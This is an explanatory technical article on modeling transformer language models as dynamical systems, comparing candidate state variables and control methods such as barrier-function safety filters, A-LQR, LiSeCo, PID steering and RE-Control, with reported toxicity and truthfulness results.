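# Choosing the state variable when modeling a transformer as a dynamical system

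## What counts as a state, and the parts of a transformer that might serve as one

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule. Control theory studies how to steer such systems by choosing their inputs. Engineers use it to keep aircraft, power grids and robot arms within limits, and in the last few years researchers have begun to apply it to large language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

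Much of the interest comes from AI safety, particularly from safety filters. A safety filter changes a system's input or state only when the system is about to leave a set of acceptable states. Under the right conditions, one can prove that the filtered system never leaves that set.

A proof that the state stays in the safe set is meaningless until someone defines the state. Physics mostly determines the choice for an aircraft, but the choice for a transformer is open, and published filters differ. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats depth in the network as time and takes the vectors of all tokens as the state. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead follows an internal vector from one generated token to the next. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026)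 defines the state as the growing string of tokens in one chapter and as the activations across layers in another.

### What makes something a state

A car's position and velocity on a straight road are enough to predict where it will be a second later, given what the driver does with the pedals in the meantime. Position alone is not enough, because a parked car at the 100-metre mark will still be there a second later, while a car passing that mark at 20 metres per second will be at 120 metres. How the car came to have its current position and velocity doesn't matter.

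A state is a quantity with this property: together with the future inputs, it fixes the system's future behavior, and nothing else about the past is needed. If chance plays a part, the state fixes the probabilities of the possible futures. In symbols, with $x_k$ for the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ for the input,

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

where in the random case the right-hand side gives a distribution over next states.

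Real machines usually need more numbers to describe their state than a car on a straight road. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a small four-rotor drone carrying a load that hangs from a rod, using a state of 16 numbers. Six are the drone's position and velocity, six are its tilt and heading and their rates of change, and four are the load's swing angles and their rates of change. Each position and angle is paired with its rate of change for the same reason as in the car example.

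A system can have more than one valid state. The car's position can be measured in metres or feet, and a state remains a state when unnecessary information is added to it, so position, velocity and yesterday's mileage still predict the car's motion. A candidate fails if it leaves out information needed to predict the future. Two histories are enough to show this if they give the candidate the same value but lead to different futures under the same inputs. For example, a parked car and a moving car at the 100-metre mark have the same position but different futures. A candidate that fails this test can still be very informative, as position is for slow cars over short times.

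Machine-learning researchers call almost any internal vector of a network a "hidden state", and control theorists who write about networks often do the same. For example, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) refers to the state at a given layer. The name does not show whether a vector is a state in the sense above, which depends on the system and on what counts as its next step.

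### How a transformer produces one token

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes the whole computation in terms of control theory, using sizes from GPT-2-small. This early OpenAI model is tiny by current standards but has the same basic design as its successors.

The text so far is a string of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. The model first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the string. This step, called the embedding, turns a text of $n$ tokens into $n$ vectors.

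These vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feedforward network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its result to what is already there. For the vector $h$ at one token position,

$$\tilde h = h + \text{Attention}(\text{all positions so far}), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \tilde h + \text{MLP}(\tilde h),$$

with a rescaling step, layer normalization, before each part. Because every layer reads from this running vector and adds to it, the vector goes by the name of residual stream. There is one residual stream per token position.

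The MLP works on each position separately, and information moves between positions only through attention. At every position, a layer computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, which encodes what to look for; a key, which encodes what the position contains; and a value, which is the content it passes on. The layer scores the newest token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Each layer of GPT-2-small does this in 12 parallel "heads", whose queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each. A mask blocks every position from attending to later ones.

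After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the string, and the procedure repeats with the longer string. If the string outgrows the context window, which is 1,024 tokens in GPT-2-small, the oldest tokens drop out.

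The mask prevents earlier positions from attending to later ones, so appending a token leaves all the earlier vectors unchanged, as long as the text fits in the window. Their keys and values also stay the same, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them for every new token. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing such caches, divides generation into a "prefill" phase, in which the model computes the cache for the prompt, and a "decode" phase, in which it processes one new token at a time and appends that token's keys and values. In GPT-2-small, each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache (12 layers, each with a key and a value of 768 numbers apiece), for a total of about 18.9 million when the window is full.

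The weights of the network do not change during any of this. They belong to the rule $f$ and not to the state.

### Layers by tokens

The computation has two indices. The layer index goes from 1 to 12 within a single token, and the token index increases by one each time the model emits a token. Pakniyat complains that control papers routinely conflate the two. The steps through the layers are deterministic and fixed in number, each with its own weights, whereas the steps from token to token are random, have no fixed end, and apply the same rule every time.

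A transformer's residual-stream vectors form a grid with a column for each token, oldest on the left, and a row for each layer, the first at the bottom. The model computes each vector from the one directly below it and, through attention, from the vectors to the left of that lower one. Each candidate for the state is a different region of this grid.

| Candidate | Place on the grid | One time step | Size in GPT-2-small |
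|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream across layers | The newest column, followed upward | Next layer | 768 numbers |
| Hidden state across tokens | One row, followed to the right | Next token | 768 numbers |
| KV cache | Keys and values from every row of every column so far | Next token | 18,432 numbers per token, growing |
| Token string | The labels under the columns | Next token | Up to 1,024 tokens |

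The newest column and any given row share one cell. For example, the newest token's vector at layer 6 belongs to both the first candidate and the second. An engineer who reads and edits those 768 numbers performs the same physical operation in both cases, but the successor differs. It is either the vector one layer up or the layer 6 vector after the model has chosen another token, so a claim about what the edit will lead to is a different claim in each case.

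### Safe sets and barrier functions

The modeler must also choose what the input $u$ represents. For a language model, it is most often an activation edit, also called steering, which changes internal vectors while the model runs. For example, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) adds a vector to the last token's residual stream at each layer. Tokens inserted into the text can also serve as inputs.

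The safe set is the set of states that the designer declares acceptable. The usual description is a function $b$ that is at least zero on acceptable states and negative elsewhere, so $b(x)$ acts as a safety margin. The set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Forward invariance applies to a system that has no inputs or whose inputs are set by a fixed controller. When the inputs can still be chosen, the corresponding property is controlled invariance, which means that from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set.

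The car example shows that a safe set is not always controlled invariant. Suppose the safe set contains every combination of position and velocity in which the car is short of a wall. A car one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 100 kilometres per hour is in this set, but braking cannot keep it there. The smaller set of combinations from which the car can still stop in time is controlled invariant, and describing it requires velocity as well as position.

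A control barrier function is a function $b$ that makes controlled invariance easy to check and enforce one step at a time. In discrete time, as *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) defines it, every state in the safe set must have an allowed input for which

$$b(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\, b(x_k),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, read the condition as a cap on the fraction of the safety margin that one step may use up. If it holds at every step, then after $k$ steps the margin is at least $(1-\gamma)^k\, b(x_0)$. This number shrinks but never turns negative, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

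The filter then solves a small optimization problem at each step. Among the inputs that satisfy the condition, it picks the one closest to the nominal input, which is the input that would apply without the filter. If the nominal input already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Take a system with a single number as its state. Left alone, it drifts upward by 3 per step, and an edit $u$ shifts it further:

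$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 3 + u_k.$$

States up to 10 are safe, so $b(x) = 10 - x$. Edits may be at most 3 in size, and the nominal edit is zero. With $\gamma = 0.5$, each step may use at most half of the remaining margin.

| $x$ now | Margin now | Margin required next | Next $x$ without an edit | Edit | Next $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
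| 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 | −2 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | −2.5 | 9.5 |

The filter makes no edits in the first two steps. It makes one at the third, even though the unedited next state, 9, would still be safe, because moving there would use up three quarters of the remaining margin. After that, the state approaches 10 without reaching it, and the edits approach −3, which would exactly cancel the drift.

With $\gamma = 1$ the condition reduces to "the next state must be safe", and the filter would make its first edit one step later. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it would intervene from the start. Both extremes worked poorly when Ravula and Ramesh put a learned barrier function on a planner for a robot arm and varied the equivalent constant. Near zero the planner is so conservative that it stalls near obstacles. Near one it takes steps too large for the linear approximation behind the correction to hold, and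 the arm collides. The best settings lay between 0.10 and 0.20. Whatever the value of $\gamma$, the standard filter minimizes only the present edit and, as *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* points out, does not account for the later corrections that this edit will make necessary.

Two changes to the example break the guarantee, and both have counterparts in language models. First, suppose that each edit can be at most 2 in size. The state then rises by at least 1 at every step whatever the filter does, so it eventually passes 10. The function $10 - x$ still separates safe states from unsafe ones perfectly, but it is no longer a control barrier function. Similarly, a classifier that detects unsafe internal vectors can't be assumed to provide a control barrier function until someone shows that the available edits are strong enough.

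Second, suppose the drift is not always 3 but depends on something that $x$ leaves out, just as a car's next position depends on its velocity. At $x = 8$, the filter applies an edit of −2, which would bring the system to 9 if the drift were 3. If the drift is 6, the system lands at 12. The filter fails because $x$ is not a state of the actual system, even though its arithmetic is correct and the proof is valid for the system it describes. Singh and colleagues restrict their guarantees to their idealized transformer, which omits the attention mask and the random sampling of tokens, and do not extend them to deployed models.

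Many papers use the continuous-time version of the barrier condition, which requires that some input $u$ satisfy $\dot b(x,u) \ge -\alpha(b(x))$. Here $\dot b$ is the rate of change of the margin $b$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$.

### Reaching states and seeing them

The reachable set from a given start is the set of states that some sequence of allowed inputs can bring the system to. A system is controllable if, from every start, the reachable set contains every state. The drifting example, with edits of up to 3, is not controllable. From 0 it can reach every positive number but no negative one, since the strongest downward edit only cancels the drift. The filter still works, because keeping a system inside a set requires less control than driving it to any chosen state. A language model might well be filterable without being controllable.

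The output of a language model often matters most, so Nosrati and colleagues also give definitions in terms of text. The reachable outputs from a starting text are those that some choice of control tokens can produce, and the model is output-controllable if every possible string is reachable from every starting text. Because this requirement is far too strict, they add a weaker one, in which the desired output must be reachable with a prompt of at most $k$ tokens in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases in some dataset.

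A system is observable if an observer can work out its state from its inputs and outputs over time. Two position readings a moment apart reveal a coasting car's velocity, so the car's state, its position and velocity, is observable from position readings. It is not observable from a speedometer alone, which never reveals where the car is. Observability depends on the observer as well as the system. A company that runs a model on its own machines can read every internal vector, whereas a user chatting with the model sees only text.

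When a filter has to estimate the state, errors in the estimate can make the filter unreliable. Wu and colleagues stress that checking a barrier function at one estimated state provides no assurance about nearby states, one of which may be the true state. They tested this by having their drone carry its load through a narrow gate. When the filter evaluated the barrier functions only at the best estimate, one of five flights got through without a collision. All five did when it used the worst case over all states compatible with the measurement error. Five flights is a small sample, but the improvement is consistent with the theory.

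A filter on a language model thus depends on its state variable in four ways, which give four questions to put to each candidate:

1. Does the candidate, together with future inputs, fix what the model does next, or at least the probabilities?
2. If a filter makes a safe set of its values forward invariant, for how many steps does the guarantee run, and what follows for the text?
3. Which of its values can activation edits or inserted tokens reach, and are they strong enough to keep it in the safe set?
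4. Who can work out its current value, and from which outputs?

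## The residual stream across layers as the state

A forward pass is one run of the network from the embedding to the logits, and it produces one token. The most common way to apply control theory to a transformer treats a single forward pass as the whole process. Time is the layer number, and the state is the residual-stream vector at that layer.

With the residual stream as the state, a transformer is in some respects easier to control than a physical machine. A drone's designer has only an approximate model of the drone and can't predict gusts of wind, whereas anyone with a language model's weights has the exact, deterministic rule that turns one layer's vector into the next. The rule is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change at any layer affects all the later ones. The vector has the same length at every layer, and software can read it or add to it at any of them. Farid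 (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, adds that researchers can repeat the run millions of times.

### One vector, with the rest of the text held fixed

With $k$ for the layer, the model is

$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k.$$

Here $z_k$ is the residual-stream vector that enters layer $k$, $\phi_k$ is everything the layer does to it (attention, MLP and the two additions), and $u_k$ is the activation edit. $\phi_k$ depends on $k$ because each layer has its own weights. Control theorists call such a system time-varying and have standard methods for it.

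The fullest version of this state includes the residual stream vectors of all tokens. Farid compares the tokens to particles that move from layer to layer, with attention as the force between them. For GPT-2-small with a full context window, this state has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 numbers. Skifstad and colleagues keep only the last token's 768 numbers, from which the transformer computes the logits.

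Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, call the result of this reduction a frozen-context map. The vectors at all earlier positions keep their values from an unedited run, and only the last token's vector varies.

Within one forward pass, freezing the context does not reduce accuracy, because the attention mask prevents an edit to the last token's vector from changing the earlier tokens' vectors. This holds only if all the edits are at the last position.

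The last token attends to the frozen vectors at every layer, so they act as constants inside $\phi_k$, with different values for different prompts. The same vector at layer 6 can therefore lead to different vectors at layer 7 after two different prompts. A controller that uses one $\phi_k$ for all prompts relies on $\phi_k$ being similar across them, which only measurement can establish.

### A-LQR step by step

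Skifstad and colleagues' controller, Activation-LQR (A-LQR), adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method from 1960 for steering linear systems while minimizing a cost function. Only the last of A-LQR's four steps takes place while the model generates text.

**Linearize each layer.** Skifstad and colleagues run the model on prompts that have the desired quality. To reduce toxicity, for example, they use prompts that a dataset scores at 0.1 or less on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. They average the last token's vectors at each layer, which gives a reference trajectory $\bar z_k$. At each point of it they compute the Jacobian $A_k$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $\phi_k$. For a small deviation $\delta z_k$ from the reference,

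$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k.$$

**Set a target for the feature.** They also average the vectors for a contrasting set of prompts, such as toxic ones, and subtract these from the first set's averages. At each layer, the difference has a length $\mu_k$ and a direction $v_k$. The product $v_k^\top z_k$ measures how strongly the feature is present in $z_k$, and the target is $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$. The user chooses one number, $\lambda$, for the whole network, and $\mu_k$ adjusts the target to the typical size of activations at each layer.

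**Work backward from the last layer.** LQR minimizes a sum over all layers of squared deviations, weighted by matrices $Q_k$, and squared edits, weighted by matrices $R_k$. The solution comes from the Riccati recursion. It starts with $S = Q$ at the last layer and moves down:

$$K_k = (S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = A_k^\top S_{k+1}\,(A_k - K_k) + Q_k.$$

The matrix $S_k$ gives the cost that a deviation at layer $k$ adds from that layer through the last, assuming the best possible edits. The gain $K_k$ converts a deviation into an edit.

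A small example shows what working backward achieves. Suppose the state is a single number, each of three layers doubles any deviation, and a squared deviation costs as much as a squared edit. The recursion gives gains of 1.6, 1.5 and 1. A controller that considers only the next layer would use a gain of 1 each time. Starting from a deviation of 1, the results are:

| Controller | Edits at the three layers | Deviation after each layer | Sum of squared edits |
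|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 8 | 0 |
| Next layer only | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| LQR | −1.6, −0.6, −0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.96 |

LQR makes most of its correction early, before the later layers can amplify the deviation, and ends up five times closer to the target for the same amount of editing. If each layer halved deviations instead, LQR's gains would all be about a quarter, because the layers would remove most of the deviation on their own.

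**Apply the feedback.** During generation, A-LQR measures the feature at each layer and adds

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The factor in parentheses is the difference between the target and the measurement. The vector $K_k v_k$ is the same for every prompt, so the edit at each layer always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign depend on the prompt. The look-ahead comes entirely from $K_k$, which turns and rescales $v_k$ according to what the later layers would do to the edit.

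A-LQR has no safe set and pulls the feature toward its target even when the text is harmless, so it is not a safety filter. It adds fairly little overhead. On Llama-3-8B, it slowed generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the stored gains took up 2 gigabytes, compared with 9.6 for the model.

### How linear the layers are

A-LQR computes its gains once and reuses them for every prompt and every token. This reuse would be exactly right if each $\phi_k$ were linear with the same coefficients for all texts, because its Jacobian would then be the same everywhere. To test how close real layers come to this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians from different prompts at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them in pairs. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the directions of largest output coincide.

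For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts on a common subject, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Llama and Qwen models gave similar results. When the set of prompts mixed code with Japanese text or with adversarial prompts, the Jacobians matched better within each kind than between kinds, but still matched somewhat between kinds.

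These scores support reusing the gains as an approximation, though a rougher one than "locally linear" suggests. A score of 0.5 is far from 1, and many steering methods intervene in the middle layers. The score also doesn't measure which inputs produce the large outputs, so two Jacobians that respond to different edits could still get a high score.

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the vector can stray from the reference trajectory. With $d_k$ for the length of the deviation $\delta z_k$, it reads

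$$d_k \le g_{1,k}\,d_1 + \sum_{i<k} g_{i+1,k}\,e_i, \qquad e_i = \tfrac12 L_i d_i^2 + \|\varepsilon_i\|.$$

The factor $g_{j,k}$ is the most that the controlled layers from $j$ up to $k-1$, each represented by its matrix $A-K$, can together stretch a deviation. The first term bounds what remains of the initial deviation, and the sum adds the errors $e_i$ from each layer. These errors have two sources. One, $\varepsilon_i$, arises because an average of many trajectories is not itself a trajectory of the network. The other is the layer's curvature, whose size is $L_i$. If the controlled layers shrink deviations strongly enough, errors from earlier layers fade and the bound stays small.

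In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. With adversarial prompts or prompts in another language, the bound became looser, but tracking remained stable. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for the deployed controller, because the values of $L_i$ are the largest found in a sample and a new prompt could exceed them. The theorem also assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation $\delta z_k$, whereas the steering rule above corrects only the part along $v_k$.

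### How edits travel through depth

Several studies have examined the path through the layers without trying to control it. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points, before every attention step and every MLP, for 1,000 passages of text. For each of the 4,096 coordinates, they correlated the values at successive points. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Some of this correlation follows from the design, since each layer adds to the vector it receives. The steps between successive vectors became longer in the last third of the network.

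Fernando and Guitchounts also displaced the vector at various layers and tracked where it went. It tended to return toward its normal path after a displacement at layers 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far away after one at the first layer or near the last. If the middle layers do pull the vector back, they will partly undo an edit made there, and a controller needs to allow for that. However, the displacements were crude, since each replaced all 4,096 of the vector's numbers with a point from a two-dimensional grid. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that the model may respond differently to subtler changes.

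Nettasinghe and Joseph tested small edits, which makes their experiment more relevant to steering. They reduced the frozen-context map of GPT-2-large, which acts on 1,280-dimensional vectors, to a 32-dimensional linear model. They used this model to predict how much a small push at each layer would change the strength of a concept, such as toxicity or irony, at the last layer. They then made the same pushes in the full network on new prompts. The predicted and measured rankings of the layers had rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on each task shown.

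The reduced model was also useful for planning edits. Spreading an edit equally over all layers generally took more energy, often two to five times as much, as the schedule that it recommended. Editing only the last layer often took ten times as much. (Energy here means the sum of the squared edit sizes.)

Average agreement rose with model size, from 0.77 for GPT-2 small to 0.81 for medium and 0.995 for large. Three models from one old family are weak evidence that this trend continues. Nettasinghe and Joseph present the reduced model as valid only near a given prompt's trajectory. They measured the concept inside the network, not in generated text.

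A few numbers may be enough because small changes in most directions fade as they pass through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three models with billions of parameters and multiplied them together to track a small change from the first layer to the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about seven of the 4,096 directions survive to the last layer. Gemma 4 E4B keeps about six and OLMo 3 7B about 42. OLMo kept about 326 before training, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

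The same measurements show why the direction of an edit matters. In Llama's early layers, the most stretched direction grows about a million times more than the least stretched one. One layer's strongest output directions align with the next layer's most sensitive input directions about as well as chance would predict. A designer therefore can't infer an edit's eventual effect from its size at the layer where it is made.

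Some researchers track only the change in the residual stream vector from one layer to the next. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) finds that these changes do not fully determine the computation, and supplements them with the vectors at selected layers. This is expected under the model $z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k$, because $\phi_k$ takes the vector $z_k$ as input, not its latest change.

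### Two controllers with simpler assumptions

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, is closer to a safety filter than A-LQR. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer to predict an attribute of the text such as toxicity. The probe's score depends on $w_k^\top z$, where $w_k$ is a vector of learned weights, and the vectors with $w_k^\top z \le c_k$ form the allowed region. If the current vector is in the region, LiSeCo leaves it alone. Otherwise it makes the shortest move to the boundary,

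$$u_k = \frac{c_k - w_k^\top z}{\|w_k\|^2}\,w_k.$$

Cheng and Amo Alonso first posed a problem much like A-LQR's, minimizing the combined size of the edits at all layers, with the layer functions linking each vector to the next. They found this too hard to solve during generation, so they dropped the link and optimized each layer separately. LiSeCo therefore requires no assumptions about how an edit propagates. This works because its edits have no size limit, so wherever the layers carry the vector, the next projection brings it back into the allowed region. LiSeCo may edit more than necessary, as the "next layer only" controller in the table does.

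In tests on three models, LiSeCo always brought the probes' scores into the chosen range, but it controlled the text less exactly. Stricter ranges made the text less toxic and less negative, but even the most extreme settings left some toxic and negative text. The probes also depend on their training data. When the task was to continue English prompts in Spanish, an automatic classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish on prompts like those in the training data, but only 0.29 on computer code. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.99 and 0.89.

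Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, start from the most popular steering method, which adds a multiple of the difference $r_k$ between the average vectors for desired and undesired prompts. They show that this amounts to proportional control, where the correction is proportional to the current error. A constant disturbance leaves a proportional controller with a lasting error, so they add the two other terms of the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry:

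$$u_k = K_p r_k + K_i\sum_{j<k} r_j + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1}).$$

The sum over earlier layers removes the lasting error but tends to overshoot, and the last term reduces the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues analyze the method by assuming that each layer multiplies the average error by the layer's average Jacobian $\bar A_k$ and adds a disturbance. Their stability proofs require that $\bar A_k(1-K_p)$ shrink every error. If a layer stretches some direction tenfold, $K_p$ must lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

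PID steering accounts for propagation in the preparation phase. In its sequential form, it computes $r_k$ after applying the edits at all lower layers, so $r_k$ reflects their average effect in the actual network. During generation, it adds the same vectors for every prompt.

Skifstad and colleagues criticize LiSeCo for reacting at each layer without anticipating later ones, which they say leads to large edits that degrade the output. They call PID steering effectively open-loop, meaning that it does not respond to measurements taken during the run. Both descriptions fit the equations. But A-LQR also computes its look-ahead from an average trajectory, and only its measurement of the feature is taken during the run. Skifstad and colleagues did not include LiSeCo in their experiments, so they have no direct comparison to support their claim about its large edits.

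### Toxicity and truthfulness

They did compare A-LQR with PID steering, and with a variant of their own, S-PID, that applies PID control to the live gap between $v_k^\top z_k$ and its target. Each model continued 1,000 prompts from a collection meant to provoke toxic text, in five rounds, with up to 100 new tokens per prompt. A classifier gave the following percentages of toxic continuations:

| Model | No edits | PID steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
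|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | not tested | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | not tested | 2.32 | 1.12 |

In their own tests, Nguyen and colleagues got similar results for PID steering, with drops from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B.

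A-LQR has the lowest toxicity in every row. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed close to those of the unedited models, except for a drop of a few points on the 70B model. The text became somewhat less natural. Its perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 9.0 to 12.3 on Gemma-2-2B and from 6.7 to 8.4 on Llama-3-8B, and more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B.

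The look-ahead's share of the gain is harder to determine. S-PID uses the same live measurement without the Jacobians, so comparing it with A-LQR isolates the look-ahead's effect fairly well. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, S-PID produced less toxic text than A-LQR on all six models whenever $\lambda$ was 1.5 or less. At higher settings, S-PID's output was mostly incoherent, while A-LQR's remained largely coherent. Planning ahead therefore seems to help mainly when the user wants a strong effect.

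Skifstad and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Truthfulness score, no edits | S-PID | A-LQR | MMLU, no edits | MMLU, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
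| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 |

The improvements are large, but they came with a drop of about seven points in general knowledge on the two Qwen models. The feature directions came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA itself, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to other questions.

### After the last layer

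The main objection to this choice of state is that the process is short. Transformers usually have 6 to about 100 layers, according to Farid, so concepts that describe long-run behavior, such as attractors, need finite-time versions. The lasting error of proportional control is another such concept, and Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated it partly on an untrained network with 150 layers.

Generating a 500-token answer takes 500 separate runs through the layers. Each run starts from the embedding of the token just sampled, and the previous run's last-layer vector affects it only through that token. Any bound that holds up to layer $L$ therefore does not extend to the next run.

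*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that steering can affect later computation by changing the representations of tokens that subsequent tokens attend to. In the frozen-context model, these representations are constants inside $\phi_k$. Edits in one pass therefore affect the constants in the next, and the layer-by-layer model has no variable to track this dependence.

In practice, Skifstad and colleagues address this by applying the controller again in every forward pass, with the same gains. The toxicity results come from continuations of up to 100 tokens, so this works at least over that length. To extend the theory, they propose treating the random choice of tokens as a disturbance, an outside influence that the controller must withstand without predicting it. They leave this extension to others.

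The proposal has some merit because a new token changes the initial deviation $\delta z_1$ in the tracking bound, and if the controlled layers shrink deviations strongly, the starting point hardly matters by the last layer. But a guarantee against disturbances needs a limit on their size, and here a disturbance can replace the whole starting vector with any of 50,257 embeddings. Each new token also changes the context, and therefore the functions $\phi_k$, while the bound applies to a single set of functions.

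LiSeCo's Spanish experiment shows that controlling the activations within each forward pass does not always change the generated text right away. The projection put the activations into the "Spanish" region at every controlled layer, starting with the first new token. Llama and Mistral tended to switch languages immediately, but Gemma needed several more tokens before its text was in Spanish.

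## The hidden state across generated tokens as the state

Another common choice of state is the residual-stream vector at a fixed layer and the newest token position, with one time step for each token the model emits. This choice is useful for controlling harmful output, because a model needs many forward passes to write an insult or a set of dangerous instructions, and the harmful words may come only after 39 harmless tokens. A controller that treats layers as time steps starts over at each token.

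Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the general argument for such a clock. They treat safety as a sequential decision problem because harm comes from a series of outputs and their consequences. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, since an AI agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes the crash by doing nothing. A filter therefore has to act while a correction is still possible.

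A single vector is also convenient because, unlike the KV cache, its size is fixed, so a small neural network can take it as input at any point in the text. The vector also holds a good deal of information about safety. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) trained small classifiers to distinguish safe from unsafe text using one such vector from Llama2-7b, and reached average test accuracies between 91% and 97%. At the last layer, the vector fully determines the next-token probabilities, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone.

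### RE-Control: a value function on the last layer

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced RE-Control, which several later methods build on. Their formal state has two parts: the KV cache $h_t$ and the last layer's vector $o_t$ at the newest position. With $y_t$ for the sampled token and $W$ for the matrix that produces the logits, the system is

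$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}(W o_t), \qquad (h_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f(h_t, y_t).$$

RE-Control relies on a value function $V$, which estimates the reward that the finished response will earn if the model continues without edits. It satisfies a Bellman equation: the value now equals the average value one token later, and at the end of the response it equals the reward itself. To learn $V$, Kong and colleagues sample several responses per prompt, score each with a reward model (a network trained on human preferences), and fit a small network so that its value at each token agrees with its value at the next. During generation, they start from a zero edit and repeat

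$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha \nabla V(s_t + u)$$

a limited number of times, where $s_t$ is the state and $\alpha$ is a small step size. This raises the predicted reward while keeping the edit small.

In the experiments, however, $V$ reads only $o_t$, and the edits change only $o_t$. Kong and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of the paper that, strictly speaking, $V$ needs the full state as its input, but they report that a small network on $o_t$ works well enough.

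The vector $o_t$ does not appear on the right-hand side of the second equation, so editing it affects later steps only by changing which token the model draws. In control terms, $o_t$ is an output, and the cache carries information forward from earlier tokens.

RE-Control nevertheless improved the responses of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. On a standard set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 favored the model's responses over the dataset's preferred ones in 57.6% of cases without edits, 64.3% with a fixed steering vector and 75.6% with RE-Control. A method that scores many candidate tokens at each step reached 74.6%, but it took 32 hours to run the test, while RE-Control took less than one.

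In later work, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep the value function and train it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This improves on RE-Control's win rates, usually by less than two percentage points. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, drop the value function. They sample whole responses with random edits, score them, and shift the edits toward those that earned high rewards. In their equations, the last-layer vector is a function of all past tokens, not of the previous vector.

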